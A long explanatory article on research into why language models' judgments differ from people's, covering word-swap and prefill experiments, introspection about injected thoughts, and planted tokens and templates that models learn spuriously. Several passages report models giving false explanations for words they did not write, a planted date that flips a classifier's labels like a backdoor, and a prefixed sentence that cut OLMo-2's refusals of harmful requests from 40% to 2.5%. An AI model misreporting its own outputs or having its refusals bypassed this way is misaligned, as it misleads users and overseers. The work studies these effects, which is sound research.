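Alberto Cetoli's *Sleight of Word Benchmark* tests this with easy questions such as "what is the capital of Australia?" While a model wrote its answer, a program replaced every "the" with the same odd word, for example "canoe". The replacements were the names of 100 everyday objects and the phrase "Mandela effect", which means a false memory that many people share. Pairing each replacement with each of 100 questions gave 10,100 trials per model. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters.

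Three of the 19 models (Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then judged every reply, including their own, and decided by majority vote which of four descriptions applied. More than one could apply to the same reply.

| Description of the reply | Share of replies, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- |
| Remarks that a word is out of place | 1–46% |
| Still gives the correct answer | 12–48% |
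| Becomes incoherent or repetitive, or gets stuck on the odd word | 62–97% |
| States that a word was substituted | 0–1.3% |

Across all the models, fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned that a word had been replaced. For instance, Gemma 4 31B answered the question about Australia with "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." It corrected the answer without mentioning the replacement.

Replies that did explain the odd word usually gave a false cause. Asked how many letters are in the alphabet, Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" to a typo in the user's question. Qwen2.5-72B followed a stray "Rowboat" with "My mistake!" and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" as an attempt to be playful.

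Even 0.1% may be too high. One reply that the judges counted came from Qwen2.5-72B, which began a list of the days of the week with "Hammock" and then wrote that hammock should be replaced with Sunday. This corrects a mistake but doesn't say that anyone had tampered with the text.

Blaming a typo is a reasonable guess, though. The question gave the models no warning that someone might interfere, and in ordinary writing an odd word is much more likely to be a slip or a joke than the work of a program that secretly swaps words. The experiment shows that models almost never volunteer the right explanation, but not whether they would give it if someone asked.

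The phrase "Mandela effect", meant as a hint, raised the overall share of replies that remarked on the odd wording from 16% to 22%, but it also raised the share that became incoherent from 78% to 89%. The share with remarks rose from 46% to 78% in Qwen2.5-14B but fell from 45% to 10% in the larger Qwen2.5-72B.

#### The rise in surprisal

Cetoli also compared the mean surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap with the mean for the same model's normal answer to the same question. Surprisal was higher after the swap in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. A rise of 0.54 nats means the tokens the model chose were typically 58% as probable as those in its normal answer, and a rise of 0.06 nats means they were typically 94% as probable.

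The models whose surprisal rose most were not the ones that commented most.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Replies that remarked on the odd word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.30 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 | 1% |

Across all 19 models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. A model's size didn't clearly predict how often it commented either.

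The rise in surprisal doesn't by itself show that the model represented the swapped-in word as foreign. The program always took the model's most probable token, so higher surprisal after a swap means that the model was less sure how to continue, and anything that disrupted the sentence would have this effect. Most replies also became incoherent, and incoherent text is hard to continue, so some of the rise may come from that. Swapping "the" for a harmless word such as "this" would have given a useful baseline, but Cetoli used only odd replacements.

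#### How people respond to errors they did not make

No people took this test, so the 1% and 46% can't be compared with a human rate. Cetoli notes that the judges may share the biases of the models they judged, and that human ratings of at least some replies would have been better.

The closest human evidence comes from typing. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes experiments by Logan and Crump in which a program secretly added errors to the text on typists' screens or corrected errors they had made. The typists reported the added errors as their own and failed to report the ones the program had corrected, yet they slowed down only after errors they had really made. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (Pinet and Nozari, 2022) analysed nearly 15,000 typing errors by 145 people and found evidence that people repair some errors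 without being aware of it.

A model that writes "My mistake!" about a word that a program inserted is doing much what those typists did. The comparison is loose, because the typists didn't slow down after inserted errors, while the models' surprisal rose after them. But in people as well as language models, reports can differ from what another measure picks up.

### How a model responds to its own text

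A swapped word would be easier to detect if a model processed its own text differently from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that larger chatbots do. Five of them, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes thunder and lightning?" The researchers then gave each model all five sets of answers, formatted as if it had written them, and measured its entropy at each token.

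Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing especially predictable prose can't explain this, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Llama-3.1-70B's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages, but these texts differ in format and content as well as author. When the models read answers to the same questions in the same format, the gap was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters. The gap was smaller in smaller models and absent at about 2 billion parameters.

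The effect also depends on training. The researchers measured it in OLMo-3 32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training.

| Latest stage of training | Entropy on the model's own text, compared with other models' text |
| --- | --- |
| Base model, trained only to predict text | About the same |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Lower in the chatbot's turn, but higher elsewhere |
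| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower in every format |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Lower in every format, by a wider margin |

The effect's early appearance is surprising, because in the two middle stages the model doesn't learn from answers it writes during training. G. and Lindsey suggest that this training makes a model more confident about its answers. Those answers then contain few surprising tokens, which makes the model even more confident about what comes next. If they are right, a model could have low entropy on its own text without any internal record of who wrote it. The researchers say they don't know how the models produce the effect.

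This matters when researchers use a chatbot to write test sentences, as they did in some of the metaphor experiments. If the same chatbot then scores those sentences, they may look more expected than equally good sentences from another source. Scoring them with a different model is safer.

#### Familiar text and the model's own text

Low entropy doesn't make a model claim a text as its own. A companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written various short texts, including about 30 of its own one-sentence summaries. The model gave an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written these summaries, and close to zero for summaries that people had written.

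It also gave a probability close to zero for famous texts such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, despite very low entropy on them. These texts almost certainly appeared many times in its training data, so they were familiar in the narrowest sense. Its answers distinguished familiar text from text it had written, which entropy alone would not have done.

The answers were still a poor guide to authorship. Llama was about as confident that it had written summaries that came from its base model. When it had written summaries as a pirate, it later gave only a 0.05 probability that they were its own. Its answers seem to depend on whether a text matches its usual style. Across 22 such characters, G. found that Llama was less likely to claim a text when the text's entropy was much higher in Llama's usual role than in the character that wrote it (a correlation of −0.81).

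### What one unexpected token does

G. and Lindsey also measured how a single token affects the model's next prediction. They took a fixed piece of text and added one token to the end, choosing it from the model's own prediction. Sometimes this was the most probable token and sometimes one much further down the list. Let H be the entropy of the prediction before the token appeared, S the surprisal of the token, and H′ the entropy of the prediction that followed it. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

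(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + b

The left side is the relative change in entropy. S − H is the token's surprisal minus the average surprisal under the model's own prediction. The number a sets how strongly entropy responds to this difference, and b is the relative change in entropy when the difference is zero.

The researchers fitted the line for Llama-3.1-70B at the start of its answers in 20 chats, for the same model reading 50 passages of web text, and for its base model reading those passages. *a* was similar in all three cases. But *b* was close to zero for web text and strongly negative in chats, so in a chat even a token of average surprise made the model more certain about what came next.

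In an invented example, a is 0.2, b is 0 for web text and −0.4 for chats, and the entropy before the token is 1.5 nats. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61 nats, so (S − H)/H is 2.07, and multiplying by a gives 0.41. On web text, the entropy rises by 41%, to 2.12 nats. In a chat, adding b reduces the rise to about 1%.

| Probability of the added token | Surprisal | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
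| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.223 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.12 | 1.52 |

The entropy was 1.50 nats before the unlikely token in the chat and 1.52 after it. A token of average surprise would have lowered it to 0.90, so the unlikely token left it 0.62 nats higher than normal. Comparing only the entropy before and after the token would miss this response. As in an insertion probe, the right comparison is with a different token in the same place.

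The difference in b may be due more to position than to chats. All the chat measurements came from the start of an answer, where the first few words often determine the topic of the rest. H also appears on both sides of the formula, which can make two quantities look more closely related than they are. Varying the token while keeping the text fixed reduces this second problem, but a direct causal test is more convincing.

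#### Changing the surprise without changing the text

The researchers therefore tried steering, which changes hidden states directly, as Abassy and colleagues did for truth. They grouped Llama's hidden states by the surprisal of the token the model had just read and averaged each group. They then pushed the hidden states in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers towards one of these averages. Although the text stayed the same, pushing towards a high-surprisal average raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards a low-surprisal average reduced it.

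The hidden states also contain information about entropy itself, but steering with it across a range of 0.93 nats changed the model's actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. Steering with surprise over a similar range changed the entropy by roughly as much as the range itself. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the entropy result looks like what Katz warned about, information that is present in the hidden states but that the model barely uses.

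### Asking the model whether it meant to say something

The evidence so far suggests that a model does not rely on the surprise signal when someone asks whether the words in its output are its own.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked them to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the start of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

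In a second version, Lindsey took a pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" and added it to the model's hidden states at the earlier sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional more often, and invented a reason why it had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on both its internal state before the word appeared and how odd "bread" looked afterwards. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the test.

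#### A separate route to the answer

G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-70B. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". When the request is open, a chatbot tends to pick the same topic repeatedly, while its base model picks many different ones. The researchers think the chatbot has already selected a topic before it writes its first word.

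They then started the chatbot's answer with a prefill such as "Haggis is". For all eight subjects they tried, the rest of the answer had higher entropy after the open request than after the specific one. The base model showed the opposite pattern. The chatbot's predictions thus changed when the answer began in a way it would probably not have chosen, even when that beginning was a good answer.

To study what the model said about prefills, the researchers told it there was a 50% chance that they had written the start of its answer. The model had to answer the request, examine its answer and give a verdict. The researchers then used patching, which replaces part of a model's internal calculations with the same part from another run. Here they replaced the stored calculations for the words of one request with those for its paired request.

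| Request | Start of the answer | Stored calculations after patching | Effect on the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think of a food | "Haggis is", written by the researchers | Describe haggis | The model no longer reports a prefill |
| Think of a food | The model's own choice | Describe haggis | The model wrongly reports a prefill |

The researchers tested the first row in the five subjects where short prefills reliably led the model to report one. Before patching, the probability of that report was between 0.56 and 0.99. Patching lowered it to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The false reports in the second row appeared in all eight subjects when counting the best of several timings, but in only five when the patch began with the first token of the answer.

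Patching worked even when the researchers did it after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the request only when it has to judge the answer.

The researchers also split the effect of the patch into the part along the hidden-state directions that represent surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder had the same effect as the full patch. So in this model, the signal that raises entropy after an unexpected token does not determine whether the model reports a prefill.

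G. and Lindsey think that patching changes the model's stored intention, meaning the topic it had planned to write about. The stored calculations also contain the request, so there is a simpler possibility. After the patch, the model may in effect be looking back at a request to describe haggis and an answer about pizza, which would be suspicious. This doesn't explain why the model reported a prefill before patching, when haggis was a reasonable answer to the request. Under either explanation, surprise did not determine whether the model reported a prefill. But this result comes from one model, well behind today's best, answering very simple requests.

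### The bias towards yes

Another problem with asking a model whether it noticed interference is that the interference can make it more likely to say yes to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added patterns to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B while it read a sentence, and asked whether it had detected an "injected thought". After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", it appeared to detect up to 97% of the strongest changes.

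They then made the same changes but asked unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The model shifted towards yes by almost the same amount, so the apparent detection was just a general bias towards yes. In the setting with the 97% result, the gap between its internal scores for "yes" and "no" moved by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when it was unrelated. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

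But the model did have some information about the change. When Hahami and colleagues changed the hidden states at one of ten sentences and asked which one it was, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A general bias towards answering yes can't help with that question. The model succeeded only when the researchers made the change in its early layers.

Not every model has this bias. Lindsey ran the same kind of check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. In 100 trials without an injected thought, Claude never reported one, although it detected only about 20% of injected thoughts under the best conditions. These experiments changed hidden states instead of tokens, so the bias could differ in size when someone swaps a word, but the same check is easy to run in either case.

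A warning that the text may have been altered doesn't help much either. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning that four large open-weight models write before they answer. The models detected the edits no better than guessing without a warning, and usually only slightly better with one. They also spotted edits to another model's reasoning about as well as edits to their own, which suggests that they looked for anything odd in the text rather than comparing it with what they would have written.

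The models were best at finding edits that stood out. When told that someone had inserted a step and asked to find it, they correctly picked out an irrelevant step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. They found a missing or reworded step only a low single-digit percentage of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that models could detect that something unusual had happened to their hidden states even when they couldn't reliably identify what.

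### Measuring the signal and the answer separately

A model can also change its behaviour without commenting. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models prefills that argued for choices they would not normally make. Across the models, their ability to identify a prefill was almost unrelated to their tendency to return to their usual choice (correlation 0.08).

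Suppose people reject a sentence because of one odd word, but a chatbot labels it acceptable. A researcher who has only the chatbot's answer might record a false acceptance and look for a wrong pattern that the model has learned. But if the odd word has a much higher surprisal than ordinary words in the same place, the model's predictions match people's judgments, and the problem is in how it answers questions. If the odd word's surprisal is low, the model is more likely to have learned a wrong pattern.

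A chatbot may also do the reverse and say that a sentence is odd when the sentence's surprisal is low throughout, perhaps because the question is worded in a way that makes yes more likely. Asking the same question about unaltered sentences will show how often it says yes when nothing is wrong. Asking which of several words is out of place avoids the yes-or-no problem, but a model might still prefer certain positions, so the odd word should appear equally often in each.

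## Cases in which a wrong learned pattern was shown to be at work

Low surprisal at a word that people find odd suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model has learned a wrong pattern. The cause is much easier to establish when researchers plant the pattern in the training data, because they know what the model could have learned and can test whether it did. Other researchers have traced or changed a model's internal calculations to find patterns that nobody planted. Most of these experiments measure labels or answers rather than sentence probabilities.

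### A date that decides the verdict

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, fine-tuned models to sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Before training, they added an irrelevant item to texts with one particular label and left the other texts alone. The item could be a date such as 2078-07-19, the name of a country or a scrap of web-page code. (They count a date as one token, though most models split it into several.)

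The date then predicts the label, but only by coincidence. The researchers define such a token by the entropy of the label given that the token is present, which is much lower than for other tokens. A word like "film" appears about equally often in good and bad reviews, so its value is near 0.69 nats, the maximum for two labels. The value is 0.20 nats for a token that appears in positive reviews 95% of the time, and zero for one that appears only in positive reviews. A low value doesn't show that the link is accidental, though, since "dreadful" also has a low value because it expresses a negative opinion.

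In the most extreme test, the researchers inserted one date in every training text of one class, then added a date to all 25,000 test texts.

| Training data | Test texts put in class 0 | Test texts put in class 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The planted date determined 98% to 99% of the verdicts. We know it was the cause because the researchers put it there and moving it to the other class reversed the result. But this dose is also the easiest to learn from, because the model could get every training text right by checking only for a date.

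#### Smaller doses

The researchers also planted items in only half the texts of a class. They measured how much more accurate the model was on test texts with the items than on test texts without them. For a 335-million-parameter model tested on film reviews, the gap was 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points when each altered text had one planted item, and 3.9 to 11.7 points when planted items made up 10% of the text's length.

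These gaps sound small, but this measure can't show a large one even when the planted token always determines the model's label. Suppose a model labels 92% of ordinary reviews correctly in both classes, and calls any review with a date positive. If dates appear only in the positive test reviews, its accuracy rises to 100% on those and stays at 92% on the negative ones, which averages 96%. That is a gap of only four points, yet the model would get every negative review wrong if dates were added to them. Testing a planted token only where it agrees with the right answer therefore understates how much it affects the model's labels.

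Most of these experiments used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The problem also occurs without LoRA. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis that extends the work, reports gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points in five models after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Large models were also affected, including one with 24 billion parameters that had a gap of 12.3 points. Longer training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In the smallest model, the gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000.

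Models with more extra weights usually relied more on a planted item when each altered text had only one, but less on planted items when the texts had many. Mateos Salles suggests that a planted item always shifts the hidden state in much the same direction, so even a few extra weights can learn to detect it, whereas learning the meaning of a review takes more capacity. He presents this explanation as consistent with the results, not as proven. It doesn't fit single dates well, since reliance on them in the 335-million-parameter model fell slightly as the number of extra weights grew.

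#### Finding the planted token

In most of the tests, the dates varied from text to text, so the models learned to respond to dates in general rather than to one string. This pattern is harder to find in the data because each date is rare, so counting how often each token occurs with each label may reveal nothing unusual. The researchers' plots of label uncertainty leave out tokens that occur in fewer than 50 texts, which would hide many of the dates.

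Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest examining the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token contributes to the processing of another. If a model relies on a planted date, its attention should concentrate there, which lowers the entropy of the attention scores. In one pair of reviews, the entropy was 6.90 with planted dates and 7.60 without, and they recommend investigating whenever one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's. But the review without dates was also much longer, and entropy tends to be higher when attention can spread over more tokens. A fairer check would compare the same review with and without the dates.

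#### Cleaning the data

Mateos Salles tried to remove planted tokens from short film reviews by having a language model paraphrase every review before training a small classifier, DistilBERT, on them. Adding the planted token at test time led to a wrong label 50.1% of the time without paraphrasing and 18.8% of the time with it.

Mateos Salles attributes the remaining 18.8% to tokens that survived the paraphrasing, but his figures cast doubt on this. When Qwen2-7B did the paraphrasing, 3% of the planted web-page code and 21% of the planted country names survived, yet the rate of wrong labels was 19% for the code and 18% for the country names. If surviving tokens were the cause, the country names should have led to more wrong labels than the code. DistilBERT also mislabelled 20% to 24% of ordinary reviews from the same collection, so much of the remainder may be errors it would have made without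 the planted tokens.

Some tokens survive far more often because the paraphrasing model treats them as meaningful. In one example, the paraphrase turned "Aquamarine", a word added to the end of "simplistic, silly and tedious", into the title of the film under review. Mistral-7B kept "Shakespeare" in 82% of the reviews where the researchers had planted it. Grammar correction programs were even less useful, keeping between 70% and 95% of planted names and figures, presumably because a correctly spelled name doesn't look like an error.

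The surviving names were enough to change most of the classifier's labels. Mateos Salles took eight combinations in which at least three quarters of the planted tokens survived, trained DistilBERT on the paraphrased texts, and then added the token for the opposite class to clean test reviews. This changed between 62% and 85% of the labels. The classifier was also more confident after a label changed than before, so its confidence did not reveal the errors.

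A person would find a sentence like "simplistic, silly and tedious. Aquamarine" odd, but would probably ignore the last word and still know that the reviewer disliked the film. The model errs because it gives that word a meaning it had only in the training data. The experiments concern labels, though, and Mateos Salles and colleagues leave open how the same kind of accident would affect a model's next-token probabilities. They chose labels partly because it is hard to say which tokens are irrelevant when every token in the vocabulary is a possible answer.

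### Sentence shape as a clue to the subject

A wrong pattern need not involve any particular word. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography often have this shape and other questions rarely do, a model could learn to treat the shape itself as a sign of geography. In symbols, the danger arises when

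P(template | subject area) ≫ P(template)

For example, a template might make up 40% of the geography questions in the training data but only 2% of all the questions.

To test whether models learn such links, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book or film, had a template with its own structure. A fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The researchers kept the wording vague because phrases like "is located in" would reveal the topic.

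They then varied the wording in four ways. Two versions kept the template and replaced words with synonyms or antonyms. A third kept the template but filled it with random words, and the fourth was a paraphrase with a different structure. They also tried each version with a template that belonged to another kind of fact. The figures below are for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

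| Wording | Correct with the usual template | Correct with another subject's template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

(A paraphrase doesn't keep the template, so in that row the second column refers to a paraphrase of the other subject's wording.)

The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, although antonyms should make the statement false or meaningless. It did much worse when the fact appeared in another subject's template, even though the names were the same. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. So the model had learned to use the sentence's form and could ignore much of what it said.

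In the paper's best-known example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string of words with the right parts of speech. This is stronger than the typical result, since accuracy with random words was only 13% to 24% across the three models. Sentence structure could therefore override a change of meaning in a fluent sentence, but it rarely produced the right answer when the words were random.

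In the training data, the template was also the main clue to which kind of fact the researchers wanted. A sentence that only associates a place with something could be about its country, its continent or its capital, so a model that followed the template was using the most helpful information it had. The experiment shows clearly that models can learn this kind of pattern, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do so when the words also make the subject clear.

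#### Models that nobody had altered

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing models, using tasks from the instruction collection FlanV2. One task was to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. When the instructions were worded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B got 85% right on the templates counted as usual for the task and 48% on the others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether OpenAI trained the model on FlanV2.

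Even the OLMo-2 result has a problem, because of how the researchers decided which templates were usual. They didn't know how often each template had appeared with each tweet, so they counted a template as usual if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as foreign if it answered wrongly. An instruction that fails in its original wording will often fail with a few synonyms too. Any model sensitive to phrasing could therefore show a drop, whether or not it links sentence shape to a subject.

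By the researchers' own criteria, a model that relies on sentence shape should also do well when its usual templates are filled with antonyms or random words. But OLMo-2-7B got only 46% right with antonyms and 15% with random words. These scores are at least as consistent with the model having learned particular words as with it having learned a grammatical form.

In a last experiment, OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers began each request with a sentence from training tasks that ask for step-by-step reasoning and never involve a refusal, the model refused 2.5%.

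| Sentence placed before the request | Requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| Exact wording from the training tasks | 2.5% |
| Synonyms, same template | 36% |
| Antonyms, same template | 20% |
| Random words, same template | 22% |
| Paraphrase, different template | 35% |

The version with synonyms barely worked better than having no added sentence, and no better than the paraphrase. If the template were responsible, this version should have worked nearly as well as the original, which has the same structure and almost the same meaning. Most of the effect seems to come from the exact words. The model may well have learned that requests in this wording never call for a refusal. That would also be a wrong learned pattern, but one tied to a familiar phrase rather than to a sentence shape. The strongest evidence for patterns tied to sentence shape remains the experiment in which the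 researchers controlled the training data.

### A name that seems known

In these cases the wrong pattern came from irrelevant words or sentence forms. A model can also recognise something correctly but mistake recognition for knowledge. People do this too, for example when someone starts to answer a quiz question about a familiar name before realising they know nothing about the person.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline a question about a named person. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and followed how the features strengthen or weaken one another. One group of features, active by default, leads the model to say that it can't answer. When the question contains a familiar name, features for familiar names suppress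 this group, and the model answers. Claude answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when the name was Michael Batkin, which was unfamiliar.

This arrangement works well unless the model recognises a name without having the relevant facts about the person. Claude recognised the name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, but when the researchers asked for one of his papers, it named a famous one that other people had written. To test the mechanism, they artificially activated the features for a known answer during the question about Michael Batkin. Claude then answered, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The question hadn't changed, so the features must have caused the invented answer.

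#### Famous, obscure and invented names

An unknown name may also be spelled unusually, so a signal that seems to track familiarity might only track odd spelling. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) separated familiarity from odd spelling in four Polish language models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that follow the patterns of Polish names. Each prompt asked who or what the name referred to, and Brzezinka measured the model's hidden activity before it began its answer.

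The simplest measures recorded whether the activity was concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. They distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Searching many layers for the best one inflates these scores, but the same search with random labels rarely scored above about 0.74. The measures also distinguished famous names from obscure real ones, with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. An artificial look can't explain that result, because both sets of names belong to real people and places.

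The signal was a poor indicator of whether the model knew the facts. It was near its maximum even in the smallest model, which gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model did so for 19. A more lenient standard, which allowed omissions and answers cut short, raised these numbers to 6 and 33, but a gap remained between recognising a name and knowing about the person.

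Of the models' 2,520 answers about athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged. Two thirds of the names were obscure or invented, so a person taking the test would probably have said "I don't know" most of the time.

#### How familiarity rises with exposure

In a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether the signal rises steadily with fame. The study covered 12 models from four families, using 240 invented names and 1,200 real names sorted into ten bands by Polish Wikipedia page views. Brzezinka trained a linear probe on each model to tell the best-known names from the invented ones, then compared the probe's scores for all the real names with their page views.

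The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in the Bielik and PLLuM families, which were trained heavily on Polish text, but at most 0.11 in Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. More training on Polish text seems to be the reason. PLLuM's developers built on two existing models by training them further in Polish, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This supports the idea that the signal reflects how much a model has read about a name, although page views are only a rough guide to that.

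Odd spelling may explain part of the probes' success. A simple program that looked only at short sequences of letters told real names from invented ones with an AUC of up to 0.79. The probes in the largest model of each family reached 0.86 to 0.93, so they detected more than spelling. The wording of the question mattered little. When Brzezinka asked the same questions in English and left the names unchanged, probes trained on the Polish questions worked almost as well.

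#### Changing the sense of familiarity

Of the largest models in the four families, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer, so Brzezinka used it to test whether familiarity affects refusals. Subtracting the model's average hidden state for unfamiliar athletes from its average for famous ones gave a direction for familiarity. Brzezinka then pushed the hidden states along this direction while the model answered.

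| Athletes | Refusals, no change | Pushed towards "familiar" | Pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

When pushed towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about, including people who don't exist. Pushes of the same size in random directions mostly produced nonsense and never produced a refusal in Polish, so the effect depends on the direction of the push.

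In the first column, where nothing was changed, Gemma refused more often for obscure real athletes than for invented ones. We would expect the opposite if odd-looking spellings triggered its refusals, but with 42 names in each group the difference could be chance.

Brzezinka changed the hidden states throughout the answer, not just when the model read the name, so the experiment shows that familiarity can control refusals but not that it normally does. The tracing in Claude helps to address this weakness. There is also some evidence from Gemma that familiarity normally controls refusals, because the famous athletes it declined to describe were mostly those with the weakest familiarity signals. Familiarity is not the only factor. Gemma refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities, so it seems to have learned special caution about people.

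Models can invent biographies for different reasons. In Claude, researchers found that the sense of knowing is too strong for what the model knows, and it suppresses a refusal that should have gone ahead. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models had no refusal to suppress, since they never refused in 1,600 answers each, even about invented names that their hidden states distinguished from real ones. Their signal was mostly right, but their training hadn't taught them to act on it. Both faults produce the same false acceptance, so the answers alone don't show which one caused it.

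### Tokens the model barely saw

Some failures look just as strange but involve no wrong pattern. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models couldn't repeat certain strings. When they asked a model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front, it typically replied with the word "distribute". People can easily read the name, copy it and guess that it has something to do with Pokémon, where Magikarp is a fish.

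SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a frequent poster on a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. The username was apparently common enough in the first to get its own token, but almost absent from the second.

A language model stores each token as a list of numbers that starts out random. Training adjusts the list when the token appears in the text, until it carries useful information about the word. If the token almost never appears, its list stays close to where it started and carries no useful information. Training also lowers the token's output probability a little each time another token comes next, and few or no examples raise it again. The model will therefore give the token an extremely low probability even where a person would expect it.

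OpenAI's later vocabularies split "SolidGoldMagikarp" into several ordinary tokens, which ended that particular failure. But *Fishing for Magikarp* (Sander Land and Max Bartolo, 2024) found undertrained tokens in many other models, mainly by looking for tokens whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, had hardly changed during training. A few such tokens can appear whenever developers choose the vocabulary separately from the training text.

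The model's error here comes from having learned too little, whereas the classifier that relied on a date had learned something false. Correcting a reliance on dates takes training examples in which the date doesn't predict the label. If a model can't interpret a token, it needs training text that contains the token, or a vocabulary that splits it into pieces the model has already learned. The names of Brzezinka's invented athletes were also new to the models, but because they consisted of ordinary tokens, the models could still interpret them and write confident biographies.

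## How to decide whether a wrong learned pattern is responsible

To find out why a model and people disagree, researchers need tests whose results would differ depending on the cause. There are four main possible causes.

The measure may be flawed, so that the score reflects something about the calculation, such as sentence length or how the model splits a word. For example, a popular scoring method for BERT favoured the nonsense about Khrushchev and a goldfish.

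The model may have correct statistics that people lack, as GPT-2 may have had about Vernon Roche.

The people may have made an error, such as overlooking a second "the", or they may have answered a different question. For example, people who prefer "The moons emerge" to "The moon emerge" are judging grammar rather than probability.

Finally, the model may have learned a wrong pattern, which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) and many other works call a spurious correlation. Showing this requires evidence about both the training data and the model's mistakes.

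The table shows what each explanation predicts. "Remains" and "shrinks" refer to the disagreement.

| Test | Flawed measure | Correct statistics people lack | Human error or different question | Wrong learned pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask people again | Remains | Shrinks if the new people know the subject | Shrinks | Remains |
| Rescore the sentences | Shrinks | Remains | May shrink | Remains |
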